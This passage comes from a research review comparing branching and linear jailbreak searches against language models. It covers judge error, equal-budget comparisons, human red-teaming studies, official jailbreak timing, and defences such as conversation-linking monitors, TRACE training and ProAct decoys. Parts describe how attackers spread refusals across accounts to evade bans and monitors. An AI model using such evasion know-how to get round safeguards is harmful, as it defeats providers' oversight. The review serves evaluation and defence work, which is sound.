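The measured benefit of extra search also depends on the judge. Chain of Attack gained an average of 20 points from the larger budget under its own judge, but only 6 when all three judges had to agree. X-Teaming's gain fell from 23 points to 16.5, and ActorBreaker's from 29 to 17. Some of the successes from the additional messages were replies that only a lenient judge would accept.

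Even so, more search helped X-Teaming under the stricter test. Across the four targets, according to all three judges, its average success rate rose from 46% with the smaller budget to 62% with the larger one, while Crescendo's rose from 49% to 50%. But X-Teaming could open new conversations, and Crescendo could not restart with either budget.

### How a search collects its judge's mistakes

A search that stops at the first reply its judge accepts gives the judge a new chance to be wrong with every message. Suppose a test has 100 goals. On 20 of them, the target gives a harmful reply half the time, and on the other 80 it never does. The judge recognises every harmful reply but also accepts 2% of the harmless ones. The expected results are:

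| Replies allowed per goal | Reported successes | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 71 | 20 | 51 |

Increasing the number of replies from 10 to 50 doubles the reported success rate but adds no genuine successes. The judge correctly classifies 98% of harmless replies, yet almost three quarters of the successes it reports after 50 replies are false. This is because the search stops when the judge reports a success, so it selects the rare harmless replies that the judge misclassifies.

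Human labels suggest that real judges can do worse than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models, all of which an automated judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, although its percentages reverse the two. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of these replies.

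The sample contains no ordinary refusals, which judges easily recognise, so those judges would do better on the full set of replies from an attack. But it is the right sample for checking reported successes, because a search that stops at the first accepted reply reports only replies of this kind.

Best-of-*N* sampling sends many randomly altered versions of one request and counts any success. It tried up to 10,000 versions per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted replies that people had confirmed.

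This correction can be too severe when a goal has several accepted replies, because only one has to be genuine. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the chance that at least one was genuine. Repeated sampling remained much more effective than taking a single reply. The correction also often reduced its measured success less, because most of its successful runs contained several harmful replies.

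The two findings are compatible. In the example above, a search that continued through all 50 replies would collect about 25 accepted replies for each goal the target is weak on, and about one for each of the others. A tester could tell the two groups apart by the number of accepted replies. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

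Adding judges is a less reliable remedy. On some goals, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The three judges in MT-JailBench are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they are not fully independent. Their agreement is a stricter measure of success, but nobody checked it against human labels.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of disagreement between judges. Translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first of eight attacks, with 96.0% success, under a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, under a language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The researchers read the 50 replies selected for one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

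### Message writing, flow control and repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues also swapped components between the five attacks to see which mattered most, testing the combinations on GPT-4o with up to 20 interactions. Replacing the way Crescendo writes its messages lowered success substantially. Changing how the attack revises a failed message made only a moderate difference, as did changing flow control, the rule for deciding whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

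This result is at most weak evidence against tree search, even though tree search is largely a matter of flow control. The researchers had to simplify the attacks to make their components interchangeable. They replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with retrying and gave each attack only one strategy to work from. The experiment therefore mostly compares rules for when to advance and when to retry, and doesn't measure how much an attack would gain by keeping several conversations open and choosing among them.

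Components also interact, so one that helps in one attack on one model may not help elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues built a new attack from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming. It outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets but did worse than Crescendo on the other two. The ranking of components on GPT-4o is therefore only a rough guide for other attacks and models.

In the comparison of repeated runs described under coverage, one strategy with random variation eventually did about as well as a list of distinct strategies. Each version ran up to 15 times, skipping goals it had already achieved. Both versions failed on some of the same goals.

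The similarity of the messages may explain why the list gained so little. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the messages from different runs were. On Llama-3-70B, the opening messages scored 0.784 with the single strategy and 0.756 with the list, so the list began with slightly more variety. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Conversations that start from different framings may converge because they all pursue the same goal, but the measure can't establish this, since messages about one goal will resemble each other whatever their framing.

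MT-JailBench shows how much budgets and judges can distort a comparison, but its main limitation here is that it does not test branching search against linear search. None of its five attacks compares several open conversations to decide which to continue, and neither Tempest nor TAP is among them.

### A tree, a line and resampling at equal cost

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, included a tree search, though only among attacks that search for a single prompt. They gave 11 attacks the same number of messages to the target and counted every reply, including refusals. The table shows success on 200 HarmBench goals within 100 messages for best-of-*N*, PAIR and TAP. PAIR ran as one long line of refinements instead of the many short streams in its original design. The same small model wrote the prompts for PAIR and TAP, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

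| Target | Best-of-*N* | PAIR (line) | TAP (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.0% | 41.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.0% | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| Average | 81.3% | 60.8% | 70.3% |

TAP's tree search beat PAIR's linear search on four of the five targets and used fewer messages on average, 40 compared with 48. This is better evidence for TAP over PAIR than the tests in which each attack kept its own budget, but it does not separate the effect of branching from that of TAP's pruning.

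Best-of-*N*, which has no attacker model and does not adapt to the replies, beat the tree search, TAP, on three targets and came close on a fourth. The ranking also depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led best-of-*N* after five messages (60.5% to 43.5%) but trailed it after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%).

Best-of-*N* may owe some of its lead to the judge, given how badly it fared against human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A second experiment by He and colleagues allowed only 20 messages per goal and used GPT-4o as a stricter judge. TAP succeeded on 50% of goals on GPT-5, 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 7%, 2% and 12% for best-of-*N*. The budget, the judge, the goals and most of the targets all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change hurt best-of-*N* most.

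Methods that send the target the same number of messages can also differ in total compute. In the second experiment, TAP called its attacker model about 50 times per goal on average, while best-of-*N* used no attacker model. Those calls may be worthwhile when access to the target is limited, but a tester who runs the target on their own hardware might do better to use the compute for more attempts.

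### Is a conversation better than asking again?

A five-turn conversation uses as many messages as five separate requests, but comparisons between multi-turn and single-turn attacks often don't account for this. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the improvement to adapting over several turns. But five independent attempts with a 35% success rate would reach 88% if every goal were equally hard, so we can't tell from the published figures how much the conversation added.

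Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any attack. None succeeded in the main test, according to the judge that follows StrongREJECT's instructions. When they collected 100 replies to each request, the same judge counted successes on 50% of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the real figure may be lower.

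Other evidence suggests that an attack can often work without the full conversation once the attacker has found the right messages. Wei and colleagues' replays needed about half of the attacker's messages on average. *M2S* (2025) rewrites whole conversations as single messages, which it describes as equally potent. But the attacker may still need the conversation to find those messages.

The best argument for multi-turn attacks is that they may reach goals that single-turn attacks cannot. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, includes messages that look harmless on their own but lead to a jailbreak within a dialogue. Repeating a blunt request might never expose that weakness, however many times the tester tries. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) gives this view qualified support. Its multi-turn method had a higher success rate than the single-turn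 version only for some combinations of task and target, but later turns always revealed failures that the first turn had not.

The difference in the number of turns weakens this argument but does not refute it. *MultiBreak* compares one attempt at a conversation with one attempt at a single prompt, and its longest conversations have six turns. With six attempts, the single prompt might have caught up on some goals. The goals that matter most to a tester are those that single prompts fail to achieve even after many attempts, and a comparison at one attempt each cannot identify them.

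Two further comparisons with more nearly equal budgets favour conversation or added context. Li and colleagues' organized conversation did far better than rewording under similar message limits, though fresh attempts would have been a stronger baseline. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) fixed the amount of text the target could process and found that fewer attempts with harmless added context did better than many short ones. The researchers calculated the results for repeated attempts with the restart formula. The added text was not a dialogue, so the comparison doesn't test whether the order of the turns matters.

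*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to a fair design. It limits multi-turn attacks to one conversation of at most five turns and adjusts the single-turn attacks to use roughly as many messages. This comparison reasonably suits a tester limited to five messages, but it is of little use for larger budgets, where the results of restarts and tree search can differ more.

On this evidence, multi-turn attacks probably succeed on some goals where repeated single requests fail, but much of their reported advantage comes from sending more messages.

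The same question arises within a tree, where a search can continue from one point several times or start from several points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyses the simpler case of choosing between several replies to one prompt and single replies to different versions of it. Suppose half of all versions succeed 40% of the time and the other half never succeed. Two replies to one randomly chosen version give a 32% chance of at least one success, while one reply to each of two randomly chosen versions gives 36%. The first figure is lower because both replies fail if the chosen version is one that never works.

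The paper proves that trying different versions of a prompt is at least as good as sampling more replies to one version when every reply takes the same compute. If further replies to one version take less compute because the target doesn't have to process the prompt again, the best choice can be a few replies to each version. Tree search involves a similar trade-off because its branches share early turns. The proof applies only to single prompts and doesn't cover attackers that learn from the replies.

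### A fair test of tree against line

A fair test would use one attacker model, one set of instructions and one list of opening framings throughout, and change only how the search spends its messages. The baseline should be a linear attack that restarts until the budget runs out. A single conversation would leave most of a large budget unused, as Crescendo could in MT-JailBench. Five versions of the search would separate the main explanations for a tree's success:

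| Search | Branches share early turns | Scores decide what continues | Conversations share memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | no | no | no |
| Restarts with memory | no | no | yes |
| Tree, random pruning | yes | no | no |
| Tree, pruning by score | yes | yes | no |
| Tree, pruning by score, with memory | yes | yes | yes |

If pruning by score does no better than random pruning, the scores are not helping. If restarts with memory match the full tree, the benefit comes from what the attacker model learns, and the tree is unnecessary. These comparisons need to change one property at a time. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of parallel searches in one attack and also changed how many replies two attacks could use. A 32-point lead for one attack became a 50-point deficit, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the experiment which change was responsible.

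Every search should have the same limit on messages to the target, including refused messages and any the attack sends only to check its progress. The results should cover every budget up to that limit, because He and colleagues' rankings changed with the budget. Researchers disagree about what else to equalise. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) combines the computation used by the attacker, target and judge into a single measure, so that totals can be compared. He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure this for closed models and that equal computation can mean very different numbers of messages to the target. Reporting messages, calls to the attacker model and calls to the judge separately would support both kinds of comparison.

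*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper instead of a common budget, because a common budget can distort the results of a method designed for a different one. This is a sensible way to check whether published results hold up. When comparing branching and linear search, researchers can guard against the same distortion by tuning the width and conversation length of each search on a separate set of goals before the main test, with equal effort spent on each.

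The judge that guides the search should not decide the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) recommends no single judge in describing its method, but it reports false alarms separately because they directly inflate success rates. A tester should therefore consider false alarms when choosing the final judge. Each search should also continue after its first apparent success and then submit the same number of replies per goal, perhaps its best three, to be labeled by people who don't know which search produced them. Submitting equal numbers gives every search the same number of chances to benefit from a labeling mistake, however many replies it produced.

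The number of goals determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a tree and restarts gave different results on a fifth of the goals, the test would need about 155 goals for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 625 goals. The 159 HarmBench goals in MT-JailBench are just enough to detect a ten-point difference. With five searches and three replies per goal, 155 goals would produce at most 2,325 replies for people to label on each target, about a third of the number in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Repeating the whole test with new random choices would show how much of a difference came from luck in the search.

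The targets should be current models on which the linear attack succeeds only some of the time. In Young's replication of Tempest, the first message almost always jailbroke Mistral Large 3, and tests on such a model can't show whether branching search works better than linear search.

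## Evidence from human testers and deployed systems

Human testers can change approach at any moment, unlike a program that searches by fixed rules. Studies of testers give some idea of when they do this and how they get stuck. Tests of deployed systems measure how long skilled people need to get past the safeguards a provider puts around a model.

### Human jailbreaks in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. (This Li is not the lead author of *SoK*.) The defences were research methods that work inside the model, without separate filters.

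The goals were 240 requests from HarmBench. The first tester had 30 minutes for each goal and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second tester started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried, again from scratch. In the final check, GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved.

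Each goal therefore got one to three separate attempts of up to 30 minutes each, or at most 90 minutes of human search, and no tester learned from an earlier tester's attempt. According to the written description, a goal got no second attempt if the first tester failed outright, so the extra effort went to goals where the target had partly complied.

The testers succeeded on more than 70% of goals against three defences and on 51.7% against the fourth. The last column below is not in the paper. It is the total time, including 30 minutes for each failed goal, divided by the number of successes.

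| Defence | Success, human testers | Success, any of six automated attacks | Minutes per successful attempt | Minutes per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 | 42 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | – | 16.5 | 29 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 | 17 |

The large gap between people and programs isn't evidence for branching, because all six automated attacks used a single turn, while the testers could hold a conversation and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. The human attempts also cost far more, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The results do show that a flexible search over conversations reached many goals that standard single-prompt attacks missed.

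The average time of a successful attempt is a poor measure of a defence's strength. RR withstood almost half the attacks, yet successful attempts against it took less time than those against LAT or CYGNET. This is because the average leaves out failures, including attempts at the hardest goals, on which testers ran out of time. When failures are counted, the defences rank in the same order as they do by success rate. These estimates are rough, because some goals had more than one tester and some testers may have given up early.

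### What testers did after a refusal

The released data contain 537 successful conversations with 2,912 attacker messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. That average is the length of the path that worked. It probably leaves out messages on paths the testers abandoned, so it can't show how widely they searched.

The better evidence is an optional survey in which testers described their experience with each defence. RR produced gibberish when triggered, and one tester wrote that a single such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, forcing them to restart or to fork it (continue from an earlier turn, a form of backtracking). Another went back to the last readable reply. LAT was also hard to bring back once it had begun to refuse. With DERTA, testers found it easier to persuade the model within the same conversation, and one reported something similar about CYGNET.

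Testers thus seem to have chosen between retrying and backtracking based on how well the target recovered from a refusal. This partly supports *GRAF*'s claim that refusals in the history lead to more refusals, but suggests the effect varies a good deal between models. The survey consists of only a handful of comments, and nobody measured how often testers took each option or how well it worked.

Some testers also carried knowledge between conversations. One used early exchanges to learn what set off the defence, then restarted with that knowledge. Another suspected that LAT and other models could "recall" exchanges that forking had apparently deleted. A model can't do this if the interface removes the text. The remaining turns may have been enough to produce the same refusal, or the interface may not have removed everything.

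### Getting out of a rut

A person can keep returning to the same idea without noticing, unlike a program that has to produce a fixed number of alternatives. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) observed 11 industry practitioners using a tool that rewrites a harmful request from the point of view of a persona, a short description of an imagined user. Like a framing, a persona gives the request a purpose and a setting. The tool also suggests further changes.

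Participants thought aloud during three sessions. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests by hand, 10 minutes working from a list of risk categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes using the persona tool. Several said the suggestions were most useful for helping them stop repeating the same strategies. Five said a suggestion had led them to a context it didn't mention.

These are self-reports, and Deng and colleagues did not measure how often people changed strategy with and without suggestions. Everyone also used the persona tool last and for the longest time, so practice could explain any improvement in that session. The finding still suggests that even professional testers can repeat themselves when they get no outside suggestions.

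The study also gives some evidence on whether it is better to open new branches or extend existing ones. Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (*r* = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (*r* = −0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. The participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded.

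Taken at face value, this favours refining a few framings over trying many. But there were only 11 testers, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.35 to 0.94 and −0.91 to −0.14). Time was also limited, so writing another persona left less time for editing. Causation may also run the other way, since a tester whose prompts keep failing has good reason to try a new persona.

What human testers cover also depends on what they are willing to write. All but one of the participants wrote a persona about themselves, and people writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they "kept pulling back". Automated attackers have a similar problem when the attacker model refuses to write a message, as happened in *ADVERSA*.

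### Searching with single prompts

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming. Nineteen of them worked on single-turn tests and three on conversations.

Yet 20 of the 22 described red teaming as a search problem, with a space of possible prompts too large to cover. They judged their work by success rate, coverage and diversity. Four pointed out that broad coverage can still be redundant when many prompts differ by only a few words, and another raised the cost of sending so many queries. The same concerns motivate branching search, but a single-turn test can branch only by trying different prompts, because it has no earlier turn to return to.

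The figure of 19 in 22 does not describe testers in general. The researchers found their participants through public datasets and papers, and single prompts are easier to publish and rerun than adaptive conversations. Fifteen participants were PhD students. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, so the interviews provide little evidence of how companies test models before release.

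The interviews may also be somewhat old. One participant said the field had existed for about a year and a half, since ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022, which would put that conversation in 2024. Researchers have published many multi-turn methods since then.

### How instructions direct a search

Testers often work from written instructions on which harms to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and identifies 13 ways in which the instructions and set-ups differ. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. None of the 13 differences is about when a tester should drop one approach and try another, although a longer exercise leaves far more room to do so.

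They then used simulated attacks to test the effect of instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each set in nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. An AI attacker model turned each of the 45 versions into 100 prompts and refined them with PAIR. Running these against five targets produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

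Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%), but short instructions had a higher success rate than long ones after adjustment for other differences. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of target model.

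The results for examples and definitions are weak evidence. Each of the five original texts came with or without them, so other differences between those texts could explain the results. The results for the kind of harm and the level of detail are stronger because the researchers varied both deliberately.

The simulations show that wording alone can shift the success rate by several percentage points, which is as large as some published differences between attacks. They don't show what people try, because no human took part and the outcome was success rather than the variety of attacks. They also don't show how instructions affect a branching search, because PAIR is a linear method.

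### Hours needed to break deployed safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which presents the findings of AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

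*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on this work by an AISI researcher, reported an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. That is a factor of 42, so the two accounts probably describe the same comparison and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Davies reported that effort also varied by topic, with biological misuse taking about five hours and other harmful content 10 minutes. A success rate averaged over mixed goals would hide this 30-fold difference. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, which fits Davies's view that better safeguards come from work on the safeguards themselves.

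AISI later tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak also worked in multi-turn settings where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version of the system.

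None of these figures separates branching from other methods, since six hours could go into refining one idea or into hundreds of abandoned conversations. Hours also can't be converted into a query budget without knowing how fast messages were sent. At the pace of the successful conversations in the 2024 study, about five messages in a quarter of an hour, a person would send roughly 130 messages in six hours, while a program that sent one every ten seconds would send 2,160. The official figures would be much easier to compare with experiments on search if they included counts of conversations, messages and refusals.

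The hours also can't be compared directly with the minutes per goal in the 2024 study, because a universal jailbreak takes longer to find but works on many requests. After finding one, an attacker can reuse it without branching. The provider can force a new search by fixing the weakness.

### The price of a failed branch

When a branch fails against a model with no added safeguards, the attacker loses only the messages and computation it used. Deployed systems can add to that loss with classifiers, rate limits and account bans.

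A classifier is a separate model that checks messages or replies and blocks those it flags as harmful. Suppose an attack gets a harmful reply from the model alone 40% of the time, and the classifier misses one in ten of those replies. The attack then succeeds 4% of the time, and the average number of independent attempts per success rises from 2.5 to 25. If every blocked reply produces the same notice, the notice also gives the search as little information as a bare refusal.

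CYGNET's public chat interface ended the conversation when it detected harmful content, but the version that Li, Han and colleagues tested let people continue. Their testers achieved 169 of the 240 goals before the safeguard fired and another 17 only by continuing afterwards. Ending the conversation would have blocked those 17 of the 186 successes, or about 9%.

Under a rate limit of 40 messages an hour, a tree search of 80 messages takes two hours. The human testers of 2024 sent about one message every three minutes, so they would never have reached that limit. The limit would slow automated restarts as much as a tree search with the same number of messages, unless the attacker could spread the restarts across accounts.

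Account bans penalize refused messages in particular. If each refused message carries a 4% risk of a ban, and replacing an account takes as much effort as sending 100 messages, then each refusal adds the effort of four extra messages on average.

| Hypothetical attack | Messages | Refusals | Cost on a bare model | Cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, many refusals | 20 | 15 | 20 | 80 |
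| Long, few refusals | 50 | 5 | 50 | 70 |

The short attack takes less effort on the bare model but more on the deployed one. A wide tree search will often resemble the short attack, because it tries many alternatives, most of which will probably fail. But a linear attack that keeps rewording a refused request also gets many refusals, and a tree search with good pruning may get fewer. A defender therefore can't use query counts from bare models to determine which kind of search would take less effort against a deployed system.

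Bans also make the branches depend on one another. If the provider can link the conversations to one user, a refusal in the weakest branch can lead it to close the account, which ends the best branch too. Guo and colleagues cited risks like this among their reasons for turning off tree search in their main evaluation.

Official testing times may not include delays that outsiders face. OpenAI supplied the requests for the GPT-5.5 test, so AISI was working with the company and may not have had to replace banned accounts. An outsider with the same skills could need longer than six hours, although many outsiders can work at once and share what they find.

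Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out the classifier and has no account to lose, so a failed branch wastes only computation. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Missing outer safeguards could explain part of that gap, but the closed models may also have had better safety training.

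## What defenders can see and do

A provider can ban a user for repeatedly triggering refusals only if it can link those refusals to each other. A linear attack usually leaves them in one conversation, while a branching search spreads them over many conversations that may each look harmless.

### Three observation scopes

Li and colleagues classify monitors by how much they observe. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message and reply, a conversation-level monitor reads the whole history, and a cross-conversation monitor analyses several linked conversations together. All three have a harder task than the judge in an attack, because the attacker gives the judge the harmful goal, while a monitor has to infer it.

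Suppose the library's chatbot receives four conversations within an hour. Each begins with the same request, word for word, for a summary of one novel's first chapter. In each, the user later asks how the novel ends.

| Conversation | Reason given for wanting the ending | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An essay on the genre | Refusal |
| 2 | A parody | Refusal |
| 3 | A check for leaks | Refusal |
| 4 | A book club | Rules out one suspect |

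A turn-level monitor finds only requests for an ending, which ordinary readers also send. A conversation-level monitor finds a reader who gives a plausible reason and gets at most one refusal. Linking the conversations reveals one goal, one copied opening, four different reasons and three refusals. Even this doesn't prove an attack, because a class working from the same worksheet could produce the shared opening and the refusals, though probably not the claim to be checking for leaks.

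A user can also create branches inside one chat window by editing a message the model refused. A monitor that reads only the visible history then misses the refusal, so the provider needs its own record of discarded turns. Li and colleagues add that this record has to preserve how the branches relate to each other, because a monitor that treats them as separate histories can miss the search even when it reads all of them.

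They did not test a monitor against a branching attack, and none of the monitors described below links conversations, so the value of linking has been argued for but not yet measured.

### What linking requires

A provider can link conversations by account, by shared opening turns or by similarity of goal. Linking by account is the simplest, but an attacker can use several accounts. If an attacker gets 15 refusals during a search and spreads them evenly over five accounts, each account has three, which may be no more than a persistent honest user would get. The provider could lower its threshold for flagging an account to three refusals, but it would then flag those honest users too. Payment details or network addresses may connect the accounts, although thousands of students at a university can share one network address.

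A provider can link branches run from different accounts by their shared opening. Branches of the same tree have identical early turns, so the provider can compare short fingerprints of the text rather than the full text. This fails for branches that start from different openings, as A, B and C did in the earlier worked example. It also produces false links when an app sends the same first message for all its users.

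Defenders can link different framings of one request by comparing the goals of conversations, but a model has to infer each goal and may get it wrong. Comparing every pair of conversations can also produce many false links. A million conversations form about 500 billion pairs, so even one false match per billion pairs would create 500 false links. A provider would probably compare only conversations on sensitive topics within a limited period.

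All of these methods require the provider to keep and compare data about people who mostly mean no harm. Linking conversations can also reveal more than any single one does, for instance when someone asks about a medicine in one and a custody hearing in another. Fingerprints and short retention periods reduce this exposure. Keeping records for a day would cover a six-hour search, which is how long AISI's experts needed for GPT-5.5, but not one spread over weeks. A provider that has promised not to store conversations can't link them afterwards. Apparently no one has published how many branching searches linking would catch, or how many honest users it would connect by mistake.

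### Consistent refusal

If a model refuses a harmful request in every framing, defenders don't need to link attempts across accounts, because an attacker gains nothing by using more of them. But the model has to refuse very consistently. If each of 12 framings has a 5% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries them all has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, the model can comply with each framing only about 0.4% of the time.

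Real framings are unlikely to be independent, so the number of goals that succeed in at least one framing may be lower than an estimate that assumes independence. This number can't be calculated from the average refusal rate, so testers should report both. Young's replication found a lower success rate on Kimi K2 Thinking, which suggests that extended reasoning might improve consistency.

### Monitors that read the conversation

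The simplest conversation-level monitor would score each turn for risk and average the scores. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found this method inherently inadequate. For example, four turns with a risk of 0.1 and one with 0.9 average 0.26, the same as five mildly sensitive turns.

*THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no training. One part reads the whole conversation for signs of escalation, and another checks each reply after the target has sent it. The check affects the decision at the next turn, on the reasoning that a single partly helpful reply rarely amounts to a complete violation. This delay is riskier against a branching search, which needs only one full success. If the attacker backtracks, the next turn also has a different history, so the warning may not carry over.

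*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate model on human-labeled dialogues to warn the target model about hidden intent. It reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success.

Another monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation history and the target's pending reply, then passes or blocks that reply. It aims to block the first reply that would enable harm, and its scoring penalises blocks that come too early. Wei and colleagues trained versions of it with rewards from different numbers of later turns. Rewards from more turns generally helped at the original blocking threshold, but the differences almost disappeared when they chose a threshold for each version on separate data. A version trained only on the current turn's reward then did nearly as well as the original. Every version still read the full history, so this doesn't show that a monitor that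 reads only the current turn would be enough. The conversations also stayed the same whatever the monitor decided, so no attacker could react to a block.

Wei and colleagues needed only about half of an attack's messages, on average, to replay it, which suggests a weakness in all these monitors. A replay gives the monitor fewer turns to judge, and the missing turns may be the ones that showed the escalation.

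### TRACE

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained the target model to assess the conversation before each reply. (An attack method in *Not All Turns Matter* has the same name.) The model lists any signs of manipulation and scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent. It then rates the overall risk from 1 to 5, and this rating determines whether it answers normally, answers cautiously or declines. The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations produced by five methods, 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 600 dialogues on sensitive but harmless subjects.

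On Llama-3.1-8B, the training reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, measured on 120 goals absent from the training data. The strongest rival defence reduced it to 31.4%. The same training reduced the rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the benefit doesn't seem limited to one model.

During attacks, the Llama model flagged signs of manipulation at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. Later turns give the model more evidence, but the 85% figure may be inflated because many successful attacks would have ended before the seventh turn. The low first-turn rate matters for branching search because a wide search that opens many short conversations gives the model little to assess in each.

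The seven attacks, which do not include Tempest, adapt to the target's replies, but none was designed to defeat TRACE. The 14.5% was therefore measured against attackers unaware of the defence. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the list of signs might avoid them or try to manipulate the written assessment.

### Limits on refusals

When a provider limits refusals, each failed branch uses up part of the attacker's allowance, but the effect depends on which conversations the provider can link to the same attacker. If the provider closes each conversation after three refusals, a search with 16 conversations can still run until it has received 48 refusals. A limit of ten refusals per account stops that search much sooner, unless the attacker spreads it across five accounts, which allow 50 in total.

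Limits on attempts work better when each attempt is less likely to succeed. Miah and colleagues ran a single-prompt attack on the Llama model with up to ten attempts per goal. Without TRACE training, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of goals within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. With it, those rates were 11.7% and 38.3%. The training thus prevented about five in six successes within three attempts but fewer than three in five within ten, so a limit of three attempts would have preserved most of the protection.

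TRACE also multiplied the effort per success by 3 to 12 in six of the seven multi-turn attacks and by 122 in the seventh, ICON. Effort was counted in turns, attempts or iterations, depending on the attack. The ICON figure is based on two successes in 120 goals, and one more success would have lowered it by about a third.

### Misleading replies

A search relies on its judge to determine when to stop, so a defender can end the search by fooling the judge. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng et al., 2025) presents ProAct, which replaces refusals with decoys. When the target refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like the forbidden content. A third model checks whether the decoy is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. If the decoy fools the attacker's judge, the judge records a success and the search ends.

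Young writes that ProAct reduces the success of multi-turn attacks to below 5%, but the original results don't support this for ProAct alone. The table gives averages of those results over six targets and four sets of goals.

| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (line, single prompts) | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| TAP (tree, single prompts) | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| DAGR (single prompts) | 78.2% | 20.9% |
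| X-Teaming (conversations) | 85.0% | 42.2% |

The success rate of X-Teaming, the only multi-turn attack, fell below 5% in just one of 24 combinations of target and goal set. On GPT-4.1-mini, combining ProAct with a filter that checks the target's replies lowered the rate to between 0% and 2%, compared with 8% to 26% for the filter alone.

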